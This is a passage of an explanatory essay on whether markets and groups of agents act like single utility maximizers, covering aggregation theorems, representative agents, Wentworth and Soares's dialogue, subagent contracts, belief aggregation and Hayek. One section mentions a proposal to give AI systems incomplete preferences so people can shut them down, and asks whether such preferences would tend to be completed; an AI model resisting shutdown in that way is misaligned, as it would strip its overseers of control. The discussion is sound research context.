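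An outsider could pump money from a single person who ranked each bundle above the other, but she can't complete even one swap with Alice and Bob. On the first occasion, Bob holds 13.5 peppers and 21.6 mushrooms, which give him a utility of about 6,299. If the outsider offers to exchange the first bundle for the second, Bob will refuse even if Alice lets him have all of the second bundle, because its 22.8 peppers and 16.5 mushrooms would give him only about 6,207. On the second occasion, Alice refuses the reverse swap for the same reason. So although the market's demand suggests a cycle between the two bundles, Alice and Bob's refusals show a preference gap.

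A longer series of trades couldn't pump them either, because each can veto any trade that would make them worse off. If they began with an inefficient division of the goods, an outsider could earn a fee by arranging the trades they had missed, but they would be no worse off by their own preferences. She could also make money by buying peppers at 4 and selling them at 5. She would then be profiting from the change in wealth, and the people she traded with would still prefer trading to not trading.

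### The Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem

Alice and Bob's contradiction required a sudden change in wealth. In the standard theory of exchange, people own goods, so any change in prices makes some people richer and others poorer. In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein asked what we can conclude about total demand in such an economy if we know only that everyone maximizes a utility function. He conjectured that in a large economy the answer is almost nothing, and Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu soon proved him right.

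The theorem concerns excess demand, which is what people want to hold at given prices minus what they already own. Take any function *f* that assigns an amount of each good, positive or negative, to each list of prices *p*, and suppose it has three properties:

1. It is continuous.
2. The total value of *f*(*p*) at prices *p* is zero, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell. This is Walras' law.
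3. Multiplying every price by the same positive number doesn't change *f*(*p*), because only relative prices matter.

For any positive number ε, however small, there is an economy of finitely many people whose total excess demand equals *f*(*p*) whenever all prices are above ε. Each person starts with a positive amount of every good and has textbook preferences, meaning that they always prefer more to less and prefer a mixture of two equally good bundles to either one. According to Chiappori and Ekeland, Mantel's first proof needed twice as many people as goods, and Debreu's needed only as many people as goods.

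An individual's excess demand has all three properties and also satisfies the weak axiom. Since *f* can violate the weak axiom, so can total excess demand. A market may then have several equilibria, or one that prices move away from after a small disturbance. *Recent Advances on Uniqueness of Competitive Equilibrium* (2024) describes economies by Toda and Walsh with three equilibria but only two people and two goods.

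Assuming more regular preferences or more similar people doesn't always avoid this. In 1976 Mantel proved a version of the theorem in which everyone has homothetic preferences. In 1986 Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch proved another in which everyone has the same preferences and receives a fixed share of total income. We can choose those shares in advance and make them nearly equal, as long as no two are exactly the same.

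These results are consistent with Eisenberg's theorem, which requires both homothetic preferences and fixed income shares. Each of the later results drops one of these conditions.

| Preferences | Income | Total demand |
|---|---|---|
| Identical and homothetic | Divided in any way | One consumer's demand, which does not depend on the division (Gorman) |
| Different but homothetic | Fixed shares | One consumer's demand, which depends on the shares (Eisenberg) |
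| Different but homothetic | Depends on the prices of what people own | Can be almost anything (Mantel) |
| Identical but not homothetic | Fixed, unequal shares | Can be almost anything (Kirman and Koch) |

The theorem guarantees that for any given *f*, some economy produces it, but that economy may be very unusual, and the theorem doesn't show how often real markets violate the weak axiom. There are also reasons to expect some regularity. Kirman reports a result by Werner Hildenbrand that if each higher income group contains fewer people than the one below it, total demand for a good falls as its price rises, even if some individuals' demand does not. Jean-Michel Grandmont found that if preferences are spread out widely enough, the market has a unique and stable equilibrium. He assumed that people stay within their budgets, but not that they maximize utility. A market can behave more regularly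 than the people in it, so orderly market demand is weak evidence that individuals are rational.

### What a representative agent represents

Kirman's 1992 article is the best-known attack on using representative agents in macroeconomics. His first objection follows from these theorems: "Individual maximization does not engender collective rationality." Economists therefore have no general justification for treating a whole economy as one maximizer. He suspects they do it because they want a unique and stable equilibrium, which a model with a single consumer provides but a model with many consumers may not.

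He also objects that the representative may change when a policy does. Paul Kupiec and Steven Sharpe studied a proposal to limit how much people can borrow to buy shares. In their model, the limit affects only some traders, so the representative who fits the market before the change no longer fits it afterwards. Such models are also hard to test, because if the data contradict one, the fault may lie with its theory of behavior or with the assumption that one person can stand for everyone. *Consumer Choice Over Shopping Baskets* (2025) reports that researchers who have only market-level data still commonly assume a representative consumer, although market demand in the paper's own model generally need not fit one.

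For our purposes, Kirman's most damaging objection is that a representative can reproduce market demand perfectly and still disagree with everyone in the market about which situation is better. In Jerison's two-person example, the representative prefers situation *a* to situation *b*, while both people prefer *b* to *a*. So even if the market's choices fit a utility function, a higher value of that function may not be better for anyone in the market.

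Sandomirskiy and Ushchev give an example in which the same total demand is compatible with opposite effects on welfare. A market spends 1 on one good and 2 on another whatever the prices. A new tariff raises the price of the first good from 1 to 32 and lowers the price of the second from 64 to 32. They measure the change in welfare by how much income people would have to gain or lose at the old prices to be as well off as at the new ones. If everyone has the same preferences, the tariff is equivalent to losing 1.5, half of the total income. But total demand would be the same if one person with an income of 1 wanted only the first good and another with an income of 2 wanted only the second. The tariff would then be equivalent to a loss of 31/32 for the first person and a gain of 2 for the second, a net gain of 33/32. (Sandomirskiy and Ushchev print 63/32, but their formula gives 33/32.)

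Jackson and Yariv require a representative who measures welfare correctly by definition, so the representative's utility for the weighted average of everyone's goods must always equal the weighted average of everyone's utilities. They also require the representative's utility function to belong to the same family as everyone else's. They prove that this is possible only if utility is linear in goods, with each good worth the same to everyone. We can move goods between people without changing the weighted average, so an extra unit must be worth the same no matter who gets it or how much they already have. Most of the utility functions economists use fail this test, including those of anyone who dislikes risk. But the test is much stricter than requiring that some utility function fit a market's demand. Alice and Bob fail it even when their wealth shares are fixed and they have an aggregate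 consumer by Eisenberg's theorem.

### What the data can rule out

Some economists concluded from the Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem that general equilibrium theory has no testable consequences, except perhaps that an equilibrium exists. Chiappori and Ekeland call this claim somewhat excessive. Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin answered it in 1996 by showing that some data on market prices and what each person owns, collected on several occasions, are incompatible with everybody maximizing a fixed utility function.

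Another constructed example shows how. On the first occasion, the market contains 10 peppers and 2 mushrooms, and the equilibrium prices are 3 for a pepper and 2 for a mushroom. Alice starts with 6 peppers, worth 18. We don't know what she buys, but she can't end up with more than the market's 2 mushrooms. If she spends the full 18, the goods she ends up with would cost at most about 15.3 at prices of 2 for a pepper and 3 for a mushroom.

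Suppose these are the prices on the second occasion, when there are 2 peppers and 10 mushrooms and Alice starts with 6 mushrooms, again worth 18. By the same reasoning, what she buys this time would have cost at most 15.3 on the first occasion. She could therefore afford each bundle when she chose the other. This violates the weak axiom however the traders divided the goods, so we can tell, without seeing any of her purchases, that Alice has no fixed utility function.

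The theorem doesn't exclude such tests, because it concerns only how total demand varies with prices. But Brown and Matzkin's method can detect irrationality in the traders, so a market could pass their test without having a utility function as a whole.

*Efficient Intra-Household Allocations* (Browning and Chiappori, 1998) is the closest thing to a direct test of a small group. It uses a series of Canadian household spending surveys to compare people living alone with couples. If a household has one utility function, its demand must satisfy a condition called Slutsky symmetry. Suppose the price of coffee rises slightly, and we give the household just enough money to make up for it. The effect on its tea purchases must equal the effect on its coffee purchases of a similar rise in the price of tea, also compensated.

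The data were compatible with symmetry for people living alone, but not for couples. Couples also failed a test of income pooling, the idea that it doesn't matter which partner receives the money. Browning and Chiappori then tested a weaker theory, in which each partner has a utility function and the two always reach an efficient decision. In this theory, prices can affect a couple's purchases in one additional way, by changing how much influence each partner has, which allows only a limited kind of departure from symmetry. The couples' data did not contradict this theory.

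This is good evidence that even two people can fail to act like one consumer. It is weaker evidence that couples decide efficiently, because a test can miss inefficiency. Couples also differ from markets because partners share many of the things they buy and care about each other. Still, each partner's influence is a hidden variable in a couple, much as each trader's wealth is in a market.

### Patience and the passage of time

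Groups can also be inconsistent over time. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) describes a household of two people, Constantine and Patience, who consume everything together and try to maximize the sum of their utilities. Each day of delay reduces the value of a reward by half for Constantine and by a fifth for Patience. They can have 10 units of utility each today or 15 each tomorrow. Waiting is worth 15 × 0.5 + 15 × 0.8 = 19.5 in total, less than the 20 they would get today, so they don't wait.

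If both rewards are a day further away, the earlier one is worth 10 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.8 = 13 and the later one 15 × 0.25 + 15 × 0.64 = 13.35. They now plan to wait, but if they add up their utilities again the next day, they will change their minds and take the 10. Neither would change their mind alone, because Constantine would always take the 10 and Patience would always wait.

Jackson and Yariv prove that when people differ in patience and share what they consume, any group utility function that respects unanimous preferences and doesn't simply follow one member must be time inconsistent. Voting doesn't help, because it leads to cycles. In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014), volunteers made choices over time on behalf of groups. Three-quarters of them were present-biased, and fewer than 2% were time consistent.

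Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that the theorem also assumes that the group judges the future in the same way every day. They show that a group can stick to its plans if each member's weight shrinks over time at that member's own discount rate. For Constantine and Patience, equal weights today become weights of 0.5 and 0.8 tomorrow. Taking 10 at once is then worth 13 and waiting for 15 is worth 13.35, so they wait as planned.

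For goods that people own separately, property rights can have the same effect. In Millner and Heal's example, twin sisters inherit a fortune, and one is more patient than the other. If each gets half and spends it as she likes, the impatient sister will run down her share faster, and nobody will need to revise the original division. A planner who came back ten years later and still gave the sisters equal weight would want to take money from the patient one. Similarly, as impatient traders in a market spend their wealth, they lose influence over what the market buys, and this change in the weights keeps the original plan in force.

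### Whether economists have proved that markets lack a utility function

Wentworth's 2019 essay argued that a market in general has no representative agent. A commenter claimed that this result was original and that nobody, in economics or elsewhere, had properly written it down. The commenter and a colleague had searched the economics literature and found only theorems about restricted kinds of representative agent.

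That is a fair description of Jackson and Yariv's theorem, and of Gorman's, which requires that demand not depend on who has the money. But it doesn't describe the Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem, which shows that some markets have excess demand that violates the weak axiom. Those markets can't have any kind of textbook representative consumer, so the commenter's claim is wrong about demand.

But Wentworth's result is about which offers a market accepts when every trader has a veto, and theorems about demand don't settle that. Alice and Bob had an aggregate consumer when their wealth shares were fixed, but they turned down an offer that this consumer would have accepted. The commenter may well be right that economists never stated this version as a theorem about representative agents, perhaps only because the proof is so short. The traders have preference gaps between allocations, as Ada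 and Ben did, and no utility function can represent preferences with gaps.

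## The view that capable traders would complete the market's preferences

Soares expects capable traders to stop passing up sure gains because they want the goods and will look for an arrangement that provides them. If the unanimity rule prevents this, Soares expects them to find a way around it.

### Paying for consent

Wentworth put two offers to Soares. In the first, Alice loses one pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, so nothing happens. If they had accepted both, Alice would have two extra peppers and Bob would have what he started with. Soares answers that Alice could then give Bob one of the extra peppers, so each would have one more pepper than they started with.

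Alice and Bob can often do better than a pepper each. Suppose the amounts are small compared with what they own, and a mushroom trades for three peppers, as it does in the dialogue's market. The first offer gives them mushrooms worth six peppers in exchange for one pepper, while the second gives them three peppers in exchange for mushrooms worth six. They should therefore take the first offer and refuse the second. If Bob gives Alice between two and five peppers for her consent, both gain more than a pepper's worth. At other prices they might prefer the second offer or both, but at least one of the two is always worth taking. This is consistent with Soares's claim, which is only that the traders will find something at least as good for both of them as a pepper each.

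Wentworth points out that the argument needs side payments at prices other than the market price. Soares replies that traders would fight to establish ways of making such payments, because they could profit from them.

Side payments work only when the gains can cover the losses. The outsider's offer of 105 peppers for 50 mushrooms did not meet this condition, so Alice and Bob would still refuse it and Carol would still accept it. Side payments can therefore stop a market from refusing bargains without giving it a utility function over totals.

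In Soares's second example, the traders can't pay each other. The market will receive one of two equally likely offers: Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, or Bob gains $1,000,000 and Alice loses $1. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each expects to gain $499,999.50. But when the offer arrives, one of them has to give up a dollar and gets nothing back. Soares thinks that traders who follow what he calls logical decision theory would give up the dollar anyway. They work out which policy would have been best to adopt in advance, and they stick to it even when it turns out to cost them money.

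Wentworth also asks how the traders would choose between deals that favor different people. They can't pick the deal with the highest total utility, because one trader's utilities can't be compared with another's. Soares agrees that utility functions alone don't settle the matter, and says it also depends on what each trader considers fair. His example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can only accept or refuse. Both players might regard a deal as fair if it gives each a utility halfway between those of their best and worst deals, and that point stays the same however we rescale their utilities. If he is right, a market's completed preferences depend partly on its traders' ideas of fairness.

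### The pizza contract

*Why Not Subagents?* turns Soares's reply into a general argument about contracts. Wentworth returned to the subject because the philosopher Elliott Thornley had proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that people can shut them down. If such systems tend to complete their preferences, that design may not last.

In the essay's example, John and David have to share one pizza, and their utilities are as follows.

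| Pizza | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Unlike with Ada's and Ben's numbers, the distances between these numbers matter as well as their order, because John and David will be comparing gambles.

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Anchovy is John's least favorite and David's favorite, so as a pair they have a preference gap between anchovy and each of the other toppings. Wentworth and Lorell call it strong incompleteness when an option is unranked against two others, one of which is preferred to the other. The small-improvement test checks for this pattern.

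Occasionally someone offers to swap John and David's pizza for a different one, and they accept if both prefer it. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. Before any offers arrive, they sign a contract in which each gives up that veto. This gives them a complete joint ranking, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

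To see what they gain from the contract, suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and then receive one offer, which is equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni or anchovy. Without the contract, the only possible change is from mushroom to pepperoni. The contract adds two more, from mushroom to anchovy and from anchovy to pepperoni, each with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

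| | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ending with mushroom | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Chance of ending with pepperoni | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Chance of ending with anchovy | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| John's expected utility | 5/3 | 11/6 |
| David's expected utility | 13/6 | 7/3 |

Together, the two new moves leave the probability of anchovy unchanged, so the contract shifts a probability of 1/6 from mushroom to pepperoni. Both parties value pepperoni one unit above mushroom, so each gains 1/6 of a unit in expectation.

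The same contract fails if they have a 3/4 chance of starting with anchovy. The move that David dislikes, from anchovy to pepperoni, then has a probability of 1/4, and the move he likes has a probability of only 1/12. He would lose 1/4 from the first and gain 2/12 from the second, so he won't sign. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery at signing. If David gives up his veto with probability 1/3, each move has a probability of 1/12, the chance of anchovy stays at 3/4, and John and David each gain 1/12. More generally, John's concession makes anchovy more likely and David's makes it less likely, so they can adjust the probability of each concession until the effects cancel out.

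*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes Harsanyi's theorem that, if people have the same beliefs, a Pareto efficient policy maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that stay fixed. Adding John's and David's utilities with equal weights gives 3 for mushroom, 4 for anchovy and 5 for pepperoni, which is the contract's ranking. If David's weight is twice John's, pepperoni and anchovy tie at 7, so moving from one to the other doesn't change the sum. The lottery over David's veto is therefore compatible with maximizing a single utility function.

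### Why only utility maximizers would be stable

The general argument in *Why Not Subagents?* has two parts. First, whenever a system's preferences are strongly incomplete, its members can find a contract like John and David's that shifts some probability from a worse option to a better one, so they have a reason to change the system's preferences.

Second, a system without strong incompleteness already has a utility function. We can sort its options into groups so that it has no preference between options in the same group. If it prefers some option in one group to some option in another, it must prefer everything in the first group to everything in the second, because any exception would be a case of strong incompleteness. Numbering the groups from worst to best then gives the utility function. The system might still refuse free swaps within a group, which an ordinary indifferent agent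 would accept, but Wentworth and Lorell set this aside by assuming that it always needs some small incentive to trade. They conclude that only utility maximizers are stable, as long as the members can sign any contract they like and their bargaining doesn't break down.

The timing of a contract matters more than this suggests. Suppose John and David already have a mushroom pizza. With the vetoes in place, they will end up with sausage if anyone offers it, pepperoni if someone offers that but nobody offers sausage, and mushroom if nobody offers either. Whatever the offers, this is the best result John could get, so no contract about vetoes can help him. If they already have anchovy, the same is true of David. In this model, they can both gain from a contract only while they don't yet know which of these pizzas they will have, for instance when they start with plain cheese. Later, one of them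 would have to pay the other to sign, but the model includes no means of payment.

The three pepper traders, Alice, Bob and Carol, are in a similar position. Before the free shipment of 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms arrived, they could have insured one another against getting none of it. Once Carol has taken it all, she has no reason to share. Contracts work well for closing gaps that depend on future events, but they do little about wealth people already own.

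Wentworth and Lorell present their conclusion to economists as a challenge. If a market has no representative agent, and therefore no utility function, its traders are missing a contract that would benefit them all, and a middleman could take a share of the gains by arranging it. The challenge is fair, but the gains may be hard to collect if contracts are expensive to write or traders hide what they know.

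### Vetoes as a Prisoner's Dilemma

Other writers on the theory of agents have made a similar argument about an imaginary agent called Atticus. Atticus has two parts, one of which prefers A to B, while the other prefers B to A. Someone offers Atticus B plus a dollar in exchange for A, and then A plus a dollar in exchange for B. Accepting both swaps would leave Atticus with A and two extra dollars, but the part that prefers A opposes the first swap and the part that prefers B opposes the second.

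If both parts knew that both offers were coming, they could agree to accept them. Agreement is harder when only one offer will come. Suppose there is an even chance that Atticus has A and can swap it for B plus a dollar, or has B and can swap it for A plus a dollar. If both parts keep their vetoes, Atticus ends up with A or B at even odds. If both give them up, Atticus gets the same odds plus a dollar, so both parts gain in expectation. Yet whichever offer arrives, one of them would have done better by vetoing it.

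Suppose each part values its favorite option at three dollars more than the other. The table shows how many dollars one part can expect from each combination of choices.

| | The other part keeps its veto | The other part gives up its veto |
|---|---|---|
| This part keeps its veto | 1.50 | 3.50 |
| This part gives up its veto | 0.50 | 2.50 |

Each part does better by keeping its veto, whatever the other does, but both do better if both give up their vetoes than if both keep them. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and Soares's million-dollar offers have the same structure.

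Players in a Prisoner's Dilemma may cooperate if they expect to meet again indefinitely, if they can make binding commitments, if they are so alike that they are bound to choose the same thing, or if each can inspect how the other makes decisions. John and David's contract is a binding commitment. Traders can sign such contracts too, and many deal with each other for years. But someone who trades anonymously and only once has no obvious way out of the dilemma, and will probably keep the veto.

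### Short-sighted traders and irreversible outcomes

John and David ignore later offers when they decide on each pizza, yet they sign a contract only because of later offers. Wentworth and Lorell admit that this is inconsistent, but suggest that it might still describe a short-sighted system shaped by a far-sighted designer or by evolution. Thornley adds that a short-sighted agent wouldn't notice what it had missed, so it would have no reason of its own to change.

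Traders fit this description poorly because they often buy things only to resell them. If many vegetarians are offering sausage pizzas in exchange for mushroom ones, John and David should sometimes accept a mushroom pizza in place of one they like better. A pizza's value to them then depends on what they can trade it for later. A mushroom pizza loses value as time runs out, or if they learn that there are fewer vegetarians than they thought. Wentworth and Lorell think that the argument would still mostly work, but that the contract would have to specify a whole policy for responding to new information. Thornley argues that far-sighted agents can also avoid the waste without filling in the gaps in their preferences, by following a different decision rule that he calls the Caprice Rule.

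A commenter raised the problem of irreversible outcomes. Suppose John and David are dying on a desert island, and a boat may come that can save only one of them. If neither cares about the other, neither will agree to let the other be saved. The commenter expected that they would fail to reach a deal and that one would kill the other. Both would be better off agreeing to a coin toss than fighting, but the loser would have to accept death when the boat arrived, and no penalty they could threaten him with would be worse. This seems to me more a problem of enforcement than of incomplete preferences, and it is less serious for traders, who usually still have something to lose after losing a bet.

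Irreversibility also blocks some of the exchanges that make a contract worthwhile. John and David benefit from their contract because they might move from mushroom to anchovy or from anchovy to pepperoni. If one of those moves can never happen, there may be no way to increase the chance of pepperoni while keeping the chance of anchovy constant. A reply in the same discussion was that we can then choose the missing preference however we like, because no choice will ever depend on it. A utility function would then still fit the system's behavior, but the system would gain nothing by adopting one.

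Another objection is that some preference gaps exist for good reason. Before having children, a person may be equally happy with the prospect of many different children. If they took a pill that kept them indifferent forever, they would later accept a small payment to replace their actual children with others. A commenter on the Atticus example said that taking the pill would be monstrous and that people should resist any pressure to take it. The parent isn't making a mistake by becoming attached to particular children. This is a strong objection to the idea that people should complete their preferences, but it matters less for markets, because few investors are attached to particular shares.

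### When traders disagree about the facts

John and David's contract also depends on their having similar beliefs about the future. In the constructed case with one offer, John gains from the full contract only if he thinks the chance of starting with mushroom is below two-thirds, and David only if he thinks it is above one-third. If John puts the chance at 80% and David at 20%, each expects to give up more than he gets. A lottery wouldn't help, because each would insist that the other be more than twice as likely to give up his veto.

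Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might save the argument. John could agree to pay David if they start with anchovy, and David could agree to pay John if they start with mushroom. Each expects to win this bet, so adding it could make the contract attractive to both. But when people with different beliefs bet against each other, they become harder to describe as a single agent.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, explains a theorem he had proved twenty years earlier. Suppose each member of a group maximizes expected utility, but they have different probabilities and different utilities. The group should also maximize expected utility, with one set of probabilities and one utility function, and prefer whatever all its members prefer. Under some technical conditions, it can do this only by copying one member's probabilities or one member's utilities.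 If the group must also respect unanimous indifference, and side with anyone who has a strict preference when nobody else objects, this is impossible.

A case with two members and two outcomes shows where the trouble comes from. Ann thinks that an event *E* is more likely than not, and she prefers outcome *c* to outcome *d*. Ben thinks *E* is less likely than not, and he prefers *d* to *c*. Both therefore prefer a plan that gives *c* if *E* happens and *d* if it doesn't to the plan that does the opposite. A group with probabilities *P* and utility function *U* agrees with them only if

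(*P*(*E*) − *P*(not *E*)) × (*U*(*c*) − *U*(*d*)) > 0.

Both factors must have the same sign, so the group must side with Ann on both her forecast of the event and her tastes over the outcomes, or with Ben on both. It can't compromise between them.

Mongin calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its richer neighbor. Some expect the bridge to end the country's old way of life and would welcome that. Others love the old way of life and expect the bridge not to change it. Mongin thinks their agreement gives an outside organization no reason to build the bridge.

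If we follow him and ignore spurious unanimity, a group can maximize expected utility after all. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004), require the group to respect unanimous choices only when those choices rest on shared beliefs. The group's utilities and probabilities are then both weighted averages of its members'.

Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, finds that such a group still can't learn properly. In his example, two gentlemen both want to fight a duel because each is confident of winning. A group that averages their beliefs and utilities prefers no duel. The gentlemen then learn that the second does not have a better weapon. Averaging their updated beliefs gives a 72% chance that the first gentleman is the stronger, but updating the group's original beliefs gives 83%. Dietrich proves that, to avoid this mismatch, the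 group must multiply its members' probabilities, each raised to a power assigned to that member, instead of averaging them.

These are good solutions for a planner, who can ask why people want something before deciding whether to give it to them. A market has no planner, so if two traders both want the duel, it goes ahead without anyone asking their reasons.

Critch and Russell instead respect every unanimous preference. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each get a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the color, but Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer that policy.

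A robot that maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities after seeing the cake will not follow this policy. Whatever the cake's color, Alice gets all of it if she has more than two-thirds of the weight, and Bob gets all of it if she has less than one-third. If her weight is between those values, the robot cuts the cake in half. To carry out the bet, the robot must change the weights when it sees the color.

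Critch's *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) gives the rule for changing the weights. The robot uses each person's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that person, and it shifts weight towards whoever better predicted what it has seen. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight rises to 90%, and she gets the cake.

The robot still maximizes a single utility function in a sense. Critch and Russell show that its policy is the best one for an imaginary agent who doesn't know whether Alice or Bob is right about the world, and who wants whatever the one who is right wants. Seeing a red cake makes this agent more confident that Alice is right, so it gives more weight to what she wants. This does not contradict Mongin's theorem, because the theorem assumes that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the state of the world, whereas the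 imaginary agent values giving Alice the cake more when the cake is red.

The result also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. That is a strong assumption for a market, where an offer to bet may give a trader reason to change their mind.

Bets in a market move money instead of weights, but they can have the same effect. In the version of the pepper market with only Alice and Bob, each trader's weight equals their share of the wealth. Suppose Alice has 10% of the wealth and gives some event an 81% chance, while Bob gives it only 1%. If their utilities are logarithmic and they bet as much as both would like, Alice will have 90% of the wealth if the event happens. That is the same change in wealth that made their combined purchases violate the weak axiom of revealed preference. So even if contracts give a market a utility function over policies, the bets among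 those contracts can leave it without a utility function over total goods.

### Wentworth's fallback

In the dialogue, Wentworth eventually accepts much of what Soares says about intelligent traders, but doubts that it applies to most of the systems we want to understand. The pancreas and the thalamus, for example, won't make side deals in ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Even the world's best financial markets are full of people who coordinate badly and might not adopt Soares's decision theory if they knew about it. Wentworth therefore still thinks existing systems are better described as hard to pump for money.

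Soares agrees that many existing optimizers are even worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps. But he considers this much weaker than Wentworth's original claim that a group of agents does not in general act like an agent.

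## Hayek's view that markets use knowledge without having aims

Wentworth and Soares disagree about what a market's aims are. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought a market has no aims, and that its great merit is that it uses knowledge no single member has. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) explained how prices do this, as part of a dispute over whether a central board could plan an economy. His account of why markets have no aims came three decades later and gets less attention.

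### The price of tin

Hayek argued that nobody ever has all the information needed to work out the best use of an economy's resources. If somebody knew every resource, every technique and everyone's preferences, this would be a problem of pure logic, which economists had already solved. Much of the information is what he calls knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place, such as the fact that a machine is standing idle or that a cargo ship is about to sail half empty. Statistics can't convey this to a central board, because they lump together things that differ in location, quality and other ways that may matter for a particular decision. The person on the spot therefore has to decide, but also needs to know enough about the rest of the economy to fit the decision in with it.

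Suppose someone finds a new use for tin, or a source of tin disappears. Either way, tin becomes more expensive, and its users have a reason to use less. They don't need to know the cause, and Hayek considers this very significant. The few people who know about the new demand send tin towards it, others fill the gap this leaves, and the effects spread to tin's substitutes and to everything made of tin. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, although perhaps only a handful know why.

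Hayek compares prices to the values that a single planner would need. Even someone who knew everything about a small economy couldn't rethink the whole plan after every change. Instead, they would give each resource a number showing how much depended on it, and consult those numbers. Prices coordinate many people in the same way that these numbers coordinate the parts of one person's plan. Hayek adds that a single mind with all the information might conceivably have reached the market's solution.

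This makes a market resemble an agent only in how it coordinates. Hayek says that the resources serve "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". He also objected to the economist Joseph Schumpeter's claim that consumers who value goods thereby value the means of producing them. The value of a smelter, for example, also depends on conditions of supply that consumers know nothing about. Hayek argued that one statement can imply another only for a mind that has both in view. That is an odd claim about logic, but he is right that nobody in the market has all the premises, so people have to reach the conclusion by trading.

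### An economy and a catallaxy

In the second volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1976), Hayek blames much confusion on the word "economy". In the strict sense, a household, a farm or a business is an economy, because it divides its means among competing ends according to one plan and one ranking of those ends. A market is a network of many such economies, with no plan or ranking of its own. Hayek calls it a catallaxy, from a Greek verb that meant "to exchange", "to admit into the community" and "to change from enemy into friend".

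People who trade don't have to agree about what their trade is for. Ada and Ben gained from their swap because their tastes differed, and Hayek expects people to gain more from exchange the more their needs differ. Traders sometimes even help strangers achieve aims they would disapprove of if they knew about them.

Hayek allows that a market maximizes something in a limited sense. When producers cut their costs at common prices, they can bring the economy to what he calls the horizon of catallactic possibilities, where nobody can have more of one good unless somebody has less of another. If people want two loaves for every bottle of wine, an economy on the horizon at that proportion is producing as much of both as it can. But other points on the horizon have different proportions, and without an agreed ranking of needs, none of these combinations is larger than the rest.

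The market determines people's incomes, which affect what they demand and therefore which combination they get. Hayek therefore accepts that it is circular to measure the importance of a need by the price people offer to meet it. In the pepper market, for example, spending shifted towards peppers as Alice grew richer, although nobody's tastes had changed. Hayek claims only that a market tends to meet each need without taking more resources from other needs than necessary, not that it meets the more important needs first.

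Hayek says that the members of a free society share a purpose, which is roughly to improve everyone's chances of getting what they want. This purpose belongs to the people who maintain the rules of property and contract, so it does not show that the market itself has an aim. Hayek writes that society "cannot think, act, value".

Hayek's argument shows that nobody gave the market a ranking of ends, but the market's behavior could still fit one. Eisenberg's theorem shows that when everyone has homothetic preferences and a fixed share of total wealth, total demand behaves as if it maximizes a utility function, though nobody planned that function. Hayek could answer that the function isn't an aim, because nobody in the market acts on it. Jerison's example supports this answer, because the representative consumer's preferences in it conflict with those of every actual consumer.

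### Buchanan's reply to Arrow

Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), names voting and the market as the two methods by which a capitalist democracy makes social choices. His impossibility theorem is about rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a social ranking. He wanted such a rule to meet four requirements:

1. The social ranking is complete and transitive.
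2. If somebody prefers X to Y and nobody prefers Y to X, society prefers X.
3. No single person's preferences always decide the result.
4. How society ranks X and Y depends only on how individuals rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four requirements. *The Austrians and the Arrow Impossibility Theorem* (Denis, 2017) quotes Arrow's view that the market meets the last requirement and so must fail another, clearly the demand for a consistent ranking. Wentworth's market fails that demand because its unanimity rule leaves some pairs of options unranked, although the rule gives transitive preferences and meets the other three requirements.

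Buchanan (1954), in *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets*, rejected the idea of testing whether a group is rational. In passages that Denis quotes, he says that calling a group rational or irrational treats it as a living thing separate from its members. The market "does not call upon individuals to make a decision collectively at all", so its choices are exactly as consistent as the individual choices that make them up. He also defended the cycles that voting can produce, because they keep a majority's decisions provisional and let the debate continue.

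Denis replies that Arrow never assumed a group mind. People who trade for their own purposes also determine who gets what, without meaning to, and we can ask whether these results form a ranking. He is right, and Buchanan's claim about consistency is false for demand, since Alice and Bob each satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference but their combined purchases violate it. A weaker form of Buchanan's complaint still holds, because an inconsistent ranking is a serious fault in a planning board that has to use it to decide, but a market can work without using any ranking.

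Boettke and Leeson, in *Hayek, Arrow, and the Problems of Democratic Decision-Making*, use this difference to argue that Arrow's theorem counts against socialist planning but not against markets. Denis objects that neither appears in the proof. He suggests that markets might instead escape the theorem because it uses only the order of each person's preferences, whereas traders bid amounts of money. If one person offers £5 for something and another offers £6, the second person gets it. But Denis admits that the first may be poorer and may enjoy it more. Comparing bids therefore depends on wealth, so Hayek's circle applies here too.

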